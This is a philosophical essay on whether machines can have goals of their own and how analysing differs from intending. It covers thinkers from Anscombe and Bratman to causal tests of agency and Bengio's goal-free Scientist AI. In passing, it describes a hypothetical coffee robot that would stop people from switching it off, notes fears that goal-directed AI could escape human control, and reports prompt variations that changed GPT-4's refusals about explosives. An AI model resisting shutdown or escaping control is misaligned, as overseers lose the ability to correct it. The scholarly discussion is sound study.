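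List argues that describing a system as a mechanism doesn't make a description in terms of goals false, since people are biophysical systems too. This answers a critic who might object that Dai's robot is also just a mechanism. List calls a state the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. By this test, the difference-making cause of the robot's firing is its preference against blue, not the exact voltages in its circuits, since slightly different voltages could have carried the same preference and produced the same shot.

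Large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, are a harder case. Some critics call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that their output fits the statistics of their input without expressing any stable belief. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might still develop states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. They consider whether this has happened to be largely an empirical question. But their argument supports only List's representational condition, because accurate representations would help a system predict text whether or not it preferred some states of the world to others.

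### Agency by degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks a single definition of agency hides too many differences, and proposes five dimensions instead. He does not discuss the two robots, but his descriptions would place them roughly as follows.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | Alexander's robot | Dai's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Behaviour that is easier to predict by attributing goals; at a high level, choosing actions by the value of their expected results | Minimal at most | High |
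| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; at a high level, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Minimal | Minimal |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone else's help | High | High |
| Planning | Coordinating decisions over time, using learned knowledge of what leads to what | None | None |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and acting for reasons | None | None |

The robots differ only in goal-directedness. Dung explains the higher level of goal-directedness using a distinction from psychology. A system under *goal-directed control* represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to calculate what to do. A system under *habitual control* has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, but doesn't represent their outcomes. Dai's robot uses goal-directed control. Alexander's lacks even habitual control, because it has never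 learned anything.

Dung holds that any agent must be at least minimally goal-directed. A robot that chose its movements at random might start moving on its own and push things over, but its activity would have no systematic purpose. A pocket calculator isn't goal-directed either. We gain nothing by supposing that it wants to get its sums right, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

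Efficacy is not central to the question of purpose. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have little efficacy, yet Dung counts them as agents who score highly on everything else. A machine that can affect the world only by advising people might likewise have goals. Lacking arms would limit what a robot could achieve, but would not by itself show that it had no goals.

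Intentionality is the only dimension that involves anything like a self. For Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. It must therefore represent some of its own states. He proposes that this is enough for intentional agency and leaves open whether something less would be. Dai's robot fails even the requirement for beliefs. Dung takes this to include adjusting one's information in response to new evidence, but the robot keeps predicting that its shots will work however many holograms it has failed to destroy.

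Reflection also has to affect what the system does. Another commenter on Alexander's essay imagined a robot that, when asked what it wants, says that a wiser, kinder version of itself should decide, and then goes back to shooting blue things. This robot uses the word "myself" fluently, but what it says about its reasons has no effect on how it uses its laser.

None of Dung's five dimensions of agency requires consciousness. He leaves consciousness out partly because it is hard to investigate, and partly because he wants the concept of agency to explain things that the concept of consciousness does not. These are good reasons to define a research term this way, but they don't show that an unconscious system could score highly on all five dimensions. Dung says this remains an open question.

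### Language agents

Systems similar to Dai's robot but more elaborate already exist. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss *language agents*, which combine a large language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a set of characters that Park and colleagues (2023) built for a simulated town called Smallville. The program stores what each character observes, retrieves the memories relevant to its situation, and uses the language model to write a plan for the day, which the character can revise as things happen.

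One character's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited the town's other residents, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without this goal, little would connect these conversations.

They then take the main theories of belief and desire and ask whether such an agent would qualify under each.

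| Theory | What it takes to desire something | Would a language agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act and think in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaving in a way that makes sense as rational, given the desire | Yes |
| Representationalism | Having an inner representation of it with the right causal powers | Yes |
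| Psychofunctionalism | Having a state with the role that the science of the human mind assigns to desire | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | Being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways | Borderline at best, unless it is conscious |
| Hedonic theory | Being disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so | Not unless it is conscious |

Wide dispositionalism and the hedonic theory mention experience, and none of the six accounts mentions a self. Representationalism gives an especially clear result. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, required states that have meaning, cause things, and largely behave as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do. A sentence in the character's memory has meaning and affects the next plan. Fodor also thought that the mind works in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that for these agents the language is English.

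Their conclusion is only as strong as the theories they start from. They mostly argue that theories which require experience are in the minority, which doesn't show that those theories are wrong. They also offer one independent argument, that we could plausibly know visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. A defender of the hedonic theory could answer that the aliens' behaviour would itself be some evidence that they felt things.

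Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree with List about companies. Nobody credits a marionette with a mind, however complex its behaviour, because each of its movements is explained by the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement. They propose that nothing controlled in this way has mental states of its own. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of her beliefs about Microsoft's action. They conclude that Microsoft is like a marionette and that its desires are a useful fiction.

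The marionette condition may be too strict. A recruit on a parade ground moves only when and how the sergeant wants, but he has beliefs of his own. One could reply that the sergeant explains only some of what the recruit does, but it would be strange if having a mind depended on having time off duty. The condition still marks a real difference between machines. Someone steering a robot by remote control thinks about every turn, whereas Dai's robot picks its own targets, and its programmer may never learn that it fired at a particular blue bucket.

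### The objection that the purpose is only the maker's

Even if Dai's robot selects its own targets, someone chose the minus sign in its utility function. Someone also wrote the party into the Smallville character's description. One may suspect that the purposes such machines serve belong only to other people.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, develops this objection with the example of an algorithm that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone can't explain this caution. The designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, and they set both the goal and the intended use. A more advanced system might choose further goals, but in her view these would be sub-goals that serve the designers'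 goals. Animals are different because they can have goals, such as survival, that nobody set for them.

Popa accepts that machines can have a minimal kind of agency. Her main concern is that people should not blame a machine for what its designers decided, and for that she only needs to show that the goal came from the designers. The machine might still have the goal too, just as a courier who has accepted a job is trying to deliver the parcel even though his employer chose the destination.

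In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) discusses a stronger version of the objection, that a machine's agency is at most derived from the original agency of its designer. He traces it to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued in 1981 that machines cannot act because forming an intention requires a first-person perspective, which no program could produce. Berkich thinks her argument relies on too narrow an idea of programming.

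Berkich illustrates that idea with a wind-up toy car. The child fits a notched plastic disk inside it, and a lever turns the wheels whenever it meets a notch, so each disk sends the car along a different route. Whoever cut the notches decided everything the car would do. Berkich then imagines changes to the toy. Sensors on the front could cut new notches when the car met an obstacle. The car could have a destination and adjust the notches depending on whether it was getting closer. It could start with a pile of different disks, throw out those that left it stuck, and use the others as templates for more. At that point, he says, the disk that ends up in the car strictly speaking has no programmer.

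His real example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the programmer must have foreseen every move. It is a weaker answer to Popa, because working out a route is what she calls a sub-goal, and the destination still came from Earth.

List notes that parents play a large part in making their children who they are, but that an adult is still an agent distinct from them. He thinks the same holds for a sufficiently autonomous machine and its designers. This shows that a purpose can originate with someone else and still belong to the person who has it, but it doesn't explain what makes the purpose that person's own.

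### What could make a purpose a system's own

Philosophers have proposed several explanations, beginning with thoughts in general. *Intentionality*, as philosophers usually use the word, is the way a thought is about something. (Dung's dimension of the same name is narrower.) John Searle held that some things have intentionality only because people give it to them. The sentence "I am thirsty" in a phrasebook is about thirst because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A thirsty man's intentionality is *original*, because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting him. Saying that a lawn is thirsty is only a manner of speaking. Searle thought that computers have only the intentionality their makers and users give them. Fourie reports that Manuel Velasquez draws a similar line for companies, whose intentions he regards as real only in an "as-if" sense, because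 intentions literally reside in conscious minds. Searle also tied original intentionality to consciousness, and without that link his distinction doesn't determine which systems have it.

On Ruth Millikan's account, the function of a part is the effect that led natural selection to preserve earlier parts of the same kind. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they exist today because earlier hearts pumped, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, which is why we can say it is failing. Behaviour alone could not settle which of a torpedo's many results was its goal, but a history of selection can at least narrow the choice. However, a part can have a function without representing a goal, as the heart does, since it contains no state that stands for circulating blood.

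Fred Dretske required an inner state to acquire its causal role through learning. Suppose a young bird has a brain state that occurs whenever it sees a certain striped caterpillar. At first the state has no effect on what the bird eats, but after one foul-tasting meal it makes the bird turn away. The state has acquired this role because of what it indicates and what happened to this particular bird. The metal strip in an old thermostat also indicates temperature, since it bends as the room cools, but it switches on the boiler because an engineer connected it to the switch. Dung adopts a weaker version of Dretske's idea, that learning contributes to autonomy by degrees. He reasons that if a system's responses are mostly built in, its designer still largely controls what it does.

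Hans Jonas, who criticised cybernetics in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), argued that the target-seeking torpedo served a purpose but did not have one of its own. He thought purpose begins with metabolism. An organism has to keep replacing the material it is made of to stay in existence, so it needs things from its surroundings in a way that no torpedo does.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned this line of thought into a definition of agency in 2009. In Fourie's summary, an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on where an observer draws it. It must actively regulate its exchanges with them. And the norms it acts by must come from the conditions of its own continued existence. In place of the last condition, Popa quotes the looser wording that the system acts "according to a certain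 goal or norm", and asks who set the norm. She can therefore attribute a minimal agency to machines, while enactivists refuse to.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain how a norm could come from self-maintenance. The liver, lungs and veins need the blood the heart pumps to keep going, and the heart needs them in return. The heart ought to pump at a certain rate because the rest of the organism depends on it. Unlike Millikan's account, which requires that hearts were useful in the past, this one requires only the organism's present organisation.

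### A thermostat, a network and a bacterium

We can apply these criteria to three examples. The first is a thermostat that someone has set to 20 degrees. The second is a neural network that steers a small vehicle to a beacon. Its makers trained it by scoring its many attempts and adjusting its connections to raise the score. The third is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The table shows what each criterion seems to imply about whether the system's purpose is its own.

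| | Thermostat | Trained network | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searle** | No, its users lend it one | No, its makers and users lend it one | No, unless it has a conscious mind |
| **Millikan** | No, its function comes from its makers | Yes, if training counts as selection | Yes, from natural selection |
| **Dretske** | No, an engineer connected the parts | Plausibly yes | No, evolution connected the parts |
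| **Jonas and the enactivists** | No | No | Yes |

All four criteria exclude the thermostat, so the objection that the purpose is only the maker's is convincing for simple devices. If the owner turns the dial from 20 to 15, nothing about the thermostat makes 20 the better temperature.

The theories disagree about the network and the bacterium. Dretske's criterion favours the network, because its inner states came to control the steering through the results of its own attempts, whereas the bacterium inherited the connection between its sugar sensors and its swimming. The enactivists consider the network's history of learning irrelevant. Its makers can store it as a file for ten years, and it will neither decay without beacons nor do anything to keep itself in existence. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three enactivist conditions to current large language models and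 conclude that these models are not agents.

A network's survival does depend on its performance, since engineers delete the ones that do badly, but it is the engineers who keep or delete it. The bacterium's own activity repairs its membrane and brings in the sugar that fuels the repair. If it swims the wrong way, it makes a mistake by a standard that nobody had to set.

Whether the network has a function in Millikan's sense depends on how broadly one defines "selection". Evolution works on a population, in which some variants leave more copies than others, whereas training usually adjusts a single set of connections a little at a time. Barandiaran and Rama note that some defenders of selected functions have extended the idea to other processes of selection and other sources of function, and training would qualify under a broad enough version. It isn't obvious that the function fails to be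 the network's own just because the makers chose the scoring rule. Shepherds gave sheepdogs their urge to herd by choosing which dogs to breed, but the urge now belongs to the dog, which will try to round up children even if the shepherd doesn't want it to.

Each theory also has trouble with cases outside the table. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact copy of a living woman, which walks to the kitchen and makes tea. The copy has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so by Millikan's and Dretske's criteria it isn't yet trying to do anything. This seems wrong to many people, although Millikan accepted such results. The case isn't a problem for the enactivists, because the copy needs to maintain itself just as the original does.

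Enactivists have more difficulty with goals that don't help the organism pursuing them survive. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies there, and a hunger striker refuses the food that would keep him alive. Natural selection easily explains the salmon. To explain the hunger striker, enactivists need norms that come from something other than metabolism, and Barandiaran and Rama propose habits as a source. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water and is carved deeper by it, because a habit grows stronger each time someone acts on it. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of interdependent habits can form an identity with its own conditions for persisting. An action can then go wrong by disrupting that web, even if it doesn't harm the body.

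This makes the enactivist account more believable when applied to people, but makes the boundary with machines less clear. Barandiaran and Rama describe a web of habits that a living body supports and that helps keep the body alive. But if a web of habits can have norms partly of its own, it is no longer obvious why the body has to be alive. A robot whose habits grew stronger with use, and fell apart when it could no longer act on them, would have something to lose even if it had no metabolism. Dai's robot has nothing like this. It represents a goal and acts on it, but it would be no worse off if every blue thing in the world stayed blue.

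## How analysing differs from intending

If somebody paints a yellow wall blue, Dai's robot updates its grid, leaves its utility function unchanged, and fires at the wall. The grid has to match the world, as beliefs and estimates do, whereas the robot acts to make the world match its preference, as people do with their desires and intentions. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A robot that only analyses would have only estimates, so direction of fit looks like a promising way to describe what it lacks.

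### The shopper and the detective

The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could end up identical, word for word. But suppose that a list has "butter" on it and the man has bought margarine. If the list is the shopper's, he made the mistake in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not put it right. If it is the detective's, the mistake is in the list. As Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains, the detective repairs a mismatch by altering the list and the shopper by altering the contents of the basket. (Anscombe also thought that people know their own intentional actions without observation, but the point about mistakes doesn't depend on that.)

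The words on a list therefore don't show which kind of list it is. A file in a heating system might contain the entry "5 p.m., 20 degrees", which could be a forecast or a setting. To find out, an engineer has to see what the system does at 5 p.m. if the room is at 17 degrees.

Anscombe found the same ambiguity in remarks about the future. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be estimating his chances or announcing a plan. She counts both as predictions and distinguishes them by how the speaker would justify them. The student is giving evidence if he says that he hasn't opened a book all year, but if he says that failing will annoy his father, he is giving what *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* describes as a reason why he finds the outcome attractive. The guide notes an awkward case in which he answers "Because I always do what I want". That seems to be evidence that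 he will fail, but only if he already intends to.

"Has to match" is harder to define, especially for a machine. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith replaced the metaphor with a claim about dispositions. Roughly, a person's belief that a wall is yellow tends to disappear when they perceive that it isn't, while a desire for it to be yellow tends to survive that perception and dispose them to paint it. An engineer could check for both dispositions in a robot.

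Some beliefs and desires have the wrong dispositions for Smith's definition. A jealous man may go on believing that his wife is unfaithful whatever he sees. A fair-weather football fan may stop wanting his team to win once it is three goals down. Smith said only that the states *tend* to behave in these ways, but then he needs a way to decide which exceptions to ignore. His definition also relies on perception. If perceiving that something isn't so means only that it looks that way, the definition is wrong about people who know they are looking at an optical illusion, since they keep their beliefs despite what they see. If it means coming to believe that it isn't so, he has defined belief in terms of belief. David Sobel and David Copp raised objections like these in 2001.

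Frost (2012) goes further and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea". Frost thinks it depends on a misleading picture of thought and action as mirror images, and prefers to explain Anscombe's two kinds of mistake by the norms that partly make up each kind of mental activity. If Frost is right, an engineer who finds that the room changes and the file doesn't has found a useful sign of a goal, but still has to explain why a cold room would be the system's *mistake*. Millikan and the enactivists disagreed over this same question about norms.

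### What an intention adds to a desire

Intentions and desires both concern how the world is to become, so direction of fit does not separate them. The woman torn between spending August in Rome and finishing her book has two desires. Michael Bratman's theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what changes when she decides on Rome.

Once she has decided, she doesn't reconsider every morning, and she looks for whatever the trip requires, such as someone to feed the cat. When a friend invites her to Norway for the same month, she declines without comparing Norway with Rome, because she cannot be in both. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Bratman thinks that such plans are usually partial and that people fill them in as the time approaches. He thinks plans are useful because they let people decide in advance for moments when they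 will have no time to think or will think badly, and let them coordinate with other people and with their future selves.

Bratman also argued that judging an option to be best is not the same as intending it. He was responding to Donald Davidson, who by 1978 had come to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Suppose a woman is choosing between two flights to Rome with the same price and times. She can judge that neither is better and still choose one. If Davidson required only a judgement that a flight is no worse than the alternatives, she would judge this of both flights and so intend to take both. Weakness of will raises a different problem, because a smoker can conclude that he ought to quit and still decide to go on smoking.

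A machine that only analyses can compare every flight to Rome, find that two are tied for first place, and print the result. Its analysis is then complete, but it hasn't settled which flight to take. A rule that picks the first flight on the list would break the tie without creating an intention in Bratman's sense. For that, the choice would also have to persist, guide later steps such as booking a train to the right airport, and exclude conflicting options.

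Philosophers have mostly questioned Bratman's claim that people are irrational if their plans conflict or they fail to intend the means necessary to carry them out. He defends these requirements by appealing to the long-run benefits of planning, but following a habit that usually helps can still be foolish in a particular case. He doesn't want to say that an intention is itself a reason to act, because then people could justify a bad action by having decided on it. Some critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think there are no such requirements, only the ordinary reasons for and against each action.

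Bratman's view also has the odd consequence that a person can try to win something without intending to win it. Suppose a woman enters two competitions whose rules forbid anyone to win both. She can sensibly try to win each, but if trying to win meant intending to win, she would have two intentions that she knew could not both succeed. Bratman concludes that she intends only to *try* in each case, and that a "guiding desire" directs her efforts. Hugh McCann objected that this creates too many states that resemble intentions. These disputes leave the basic role of intention fairly secure, and a machine could have a state with that role. A satnav that keeps to a chosen route, works out the turns from it and ignores side roads already has a crude version of such a state.

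### Intended and foreseen effects

People foresee many effects of their actions that they do not intend. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house's supply and realises that the water is poisoned. Asked why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. In Anscombe's view, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, because it gives no reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead says that the man poisons them *intentionally*, because he knows what he is doing, but does not *intend* to poison them.

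Either way, he is obviously to blame, and Anscombe doubted that a man can determine what he intends just by saying so. If he had been promised a legacy when the householder died, we would not believe what he said about his intentions. An effect may also be completely unforeseen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, a person alerts a burglar by turning on a light, without knowing the burglar is there.

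Analysis can have foreseen effects too. A traffic analyst who reports a jam on the ring road may know that drivers will switch to the high street, but he is still only analysing if he would have reported the jam regardless. Similarly, a system can predict the effects of its output without having them as goals. Whether it is only analysing depends on whether the predicted effects influence which output it produces.

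### Two programs and an umbrella

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. On a scale of how bad things are, carrying an umbrella rates 1, because of the effort, and getting wet rates 10. One program, the forecaster, reports the chance of rain. Another, the decider, controls a small robot that accompanies its owner and can carry an umbrella for her.

If the robot carries the umbrella, the loss is 1 whether or not it rains. If it leaves the umbrella behind, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the decider has the robot carry it. Now suppose the umbrella leaks too badly to give any protection. Carrying it then has an expected loss of 1 + 3 = 4, while leaving it behind still has an expected loss of 3. The decider now has the robot leave it behind, although the forecaster reports 0.3 in both cases.

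| | Expected loss if carried | Expected loss if left | Decider | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound umbrella, chance of rain 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Carries it | Reports 0.3 |
| Leaking umbrella, chance of rain 0.3 | 4 | 3 | Leaves it | Reports 0.3 |
| Sound umbrella, chance of rain 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | Leaves it | Reports 0.05 |

The last row shows that the forecaster responds to signs of rain but not to what anyone can achieve with its report, whereas the decider responds to both.

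The forecaster and the decider could run on identical computers and use the same weather data, and the decider depends on the forecaster's number. They differ in how they select their outputs. A forecaster that raised its probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6 because listeners complain when they get wet would no longer be only analysing, even though it would still just print numbers.

### A causal test

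In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this difference into a definition. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

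0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose that someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did *not* choose, with the probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 reversed. Choosing right now gives a chance of only 0.3, so a mouse that has learned about the new ice should choose left.

Kenton and colleagues also test what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means. They also check what happens when an output loses all its effects. The decider would have no reason to consider the weather if carrying the umbrella made no difference to anything. The forecaster would still change its report from 0.3 to 0.05 as the sky cleared, even if nobody read it, so it doesn't respond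 to the sky in order to bring something about.

The system must be able to find out when its actions have new effects. Dai's robot never revises its predictions, so it would go on firing if its laser stopped working. The robot meets this requirement if we count it together with an engineer who corrects its predictions, but not on its own. This seems fair, because the robot has a goal but cannot learn how to reach it.

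Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result for thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error, whose training process adapts but whose finished program generally does not. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This also means we cannot use the test to tell whether a purpose belongs to the machine or its makers until we decide what counts as part of the machine.

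The forecaster shows why that decision matters. Suppose that its makers trained it by penalising the squared error of each report. If it reports *r* when the chance of rain is 0.3, its expected penalty is

0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r²

which is smallest when *r* is 0.3. If the makers had tripled the penalty for errors on rainy days, the best report would have been 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. The trained forecaster's reports therefore depend on what the reports did to its score, although they don't depend on umbrellas. Kenton and colleagues reach a comparable conclusion about a common design in which one component, the *critic*, predicts how much reward each action will bring and another, the *actor*, follows its advice. In their analysis the critic is a decision-maker with a goal of its own, a small prediction error.

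Training a forecaster on accuracy is compatible with only analysing, as long as the score measures only accuracy and the reports cannot change the weather. With the ordinary penalty, the only effect that shaped the forecaster's reports was their agreement with the weather, which is what makes them estimates. With the lopsided penalty, 0.56 is no longer an estimate of the chance of rain. Proposals such as Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's design for a machine that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, depend on meeting these two conditions on the score and the reports.

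Kenton and colleagues also admit that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes. If someone studying the mouse leaves the cheese out of the model, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

### Intention as a reason for choosing

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to define what an agent intends. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

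In the umbrella case, if the owner were guaranteed to stay dry even without the umbrella, leaving it at home would have an expected loss of 0, which is better than the loss of 1 from carrying it. Keeping her dry was therefore an intended outcome. Suppose the umbrella also drips on the hall carpet afterwards, and the decider predicts this but gives it no weight. A guarantee that the carpet will get wet anyway doesn't reduce the expected loss of leaving the umbrella, which is still 3, so the wet carpet was foreseen but not intended.

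Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so under their definition he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and, if necessary, stop people from switching it off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

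A person may need several reasons to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. If one of them were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action as good. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in that set.

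Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires less than Bratman's. They define the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. A decider must represent a goal to choose to carry an umbrella to keep someone dry, but it could recalculate everything at each street corner without ever committing to a plan.

Investigators can rarely inspect a system's expectations, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which someone guarantees an outcome in advance and sees whether the system's behaviour changes. They tried this with GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence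 that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive either let GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. The same worry applies to the ambulance case, since any sentence added to a prompt is also new evidence about the situation.

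They prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition of intention if the system would choose optimally after every possible change and would switch only when it gained by switching. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the test to be useful. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their account of agency on the causal test. They think that a self-driving car models how steering and braking change its position, but that language models capture only correlations between prompts and responses. If they are right, the aspirin trial shows that GPT-4's advice depends on the situation described, but not that GPT-4 chose the advice for its effects.

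### Whether inquiry is already purposive

So far, the forecaster has received its data, but people who analyse things usually have to decide what to examine, and that seems to involve purposes.

The umbrella example shows how such a choice can serve a practical goal. If the decider could learn for certain whether it will rain, it would have the robot carry the sound umbrella only on rainy days, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Without this information its loss is 1, so the information is worth up to 0.7. If the umbrella leaks, the information is worth nothing, because the decider would have the robot leave the umbrella behind either way.

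An inquirer may also want the truth for its own sake. For example, a forecaster might be able to check only one instrument before it reports, and choose the one it expects to improve its estimate most. It usually picks the barometer, but if it learns that the barometer is broken, it picks the satellite picture. Its choice would change if checking the barometer had different effects, so it passes the causal test, with a better estimate as its goal. It has this goal without caring how the weather affects people.

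A machine that chooses its evidence in this way does more than analyse in the strict sense. It has at least one represented goal, even if everything it reports is an honest estimate. Pursuing even a harmless-sounding goal like this could mean cutting down a tree to count its rings. A program that reads the same ten instruments every hour does not have this goal. Alexander's robot with the printer doesn't either, because its camera makes the same sweep whatever it has seen.

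One might object that thinking is an action, so even the step from evidence to estimate has a purpose. Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Ballistics* (2003) that very little of thinking is action. We can turn our attention to a problem and bring it back when it wanders, but then we mostly have to wait for thoughts to come. Somebody who hears "seven times eight" and knows the answer doesn't do anything to make "fifty-six" occur to him. Other philosophers, such as Christopher Peacocke, count judging and calculating as mental actions. Long division seems to support their view, because a person has to choose a method and carry out the steps in order.

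Strawson seems to be right at least that inquirers don't choose their conclusions. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the chance of rain is 0.9, you can say you believe it and look for dark clouds, but you can't form the belief just because it would pay. In long division, you choose the method but not the answer. Inquirers therefore choose questions, methods and evidence for a purpose, but the resulting estimate doesn't have to be one they chose for its effects.

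### Whether goals are a kind of prediction

Theories that treat intentions as predictions pose a more radical challenge. Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. People normally express an intention by saying "I am going to", and, as Paul Grice observed, it is odd to say "I intend to go, but I might not", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be other explanations of these ways of speaking. David Velleman and others go further and identify intentions with a kind of belief. Even if Velleman is right, Anscombe's question about justification still distinguishes the student who expects to fail from the one who plans to, because only the first bases his belief on evidence that he will fail.

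*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies a similar idea to the whole brain. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and works to reduce the error. It can change the prediction, which is perception, or move the body so that the prediction comes true, which is action. When a man reaches for a glass, his brain predicts the sensations of an arm already moving towards it, and his muscles move the arm to match.

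If the heating system has the entry "20 degrees" and the room is at 17, it can remove the error by changing the entry to 17 or by switching on the boiler. The same number can serve as an estimate, if the system changes the entry to match the room, or as a goal, if it heats the room to match the entry.

One objection is that a creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors would find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would be surprising. Friston answered this *dark-room problem* in a 2012 dialogue with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, arguing that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. Humans expect to eat, move about and meet other people, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them more and more as they grew hungry. In later versions of the theory, an agent also favours actions that will reduce its uncertainty, which gives it a reason to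 explore.

The reply explains why people leave dark rooms, but only by using "expect" in an unusual way. A man locked in a cellar for three days has excellent evidence that he will not be fed today. If he still "expects" food in Friston's sense, his expectation is not an estimate based on that evidence.

We can show this numerically by translating the umbrella example into active inference, which represents preferences as probabilities and measures the surprise of an outcome by the negative logarithm of its probability. To make getting wet 10 units worse than staying dry, we have to make the owner's staying dry about 22,000 times as probable as her getting wet. The decider must therefore "expect" her to stay dry with a probability of about 0.99995. But to predict what will happen if the robot leaves the umbrella at home, the decider also needs the ordinary probability that she will stay dry,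 which is 0.7. When the clouds thicken, it should lower the 0.7 but not the 0.99995.

Active inference can describe goals and estimates in the same mathematical terms, but a system that chooses its actions still needs both, and the forecaster has only the estimate.

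## A machine designed only to predict

A machine that only analysed would have to predict events that a prediction cannot affect, such as rain, and events that it can, such as a bank failing because somebody well known said it would. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has led the most developed attempt to design such a machine, which he calls Scientist AI. He fears that highly capable machines with their own goals could escape human control, so he wants one that understands the world but has no goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares it to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which would have no preference about what happens.

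### Three pillars of agency

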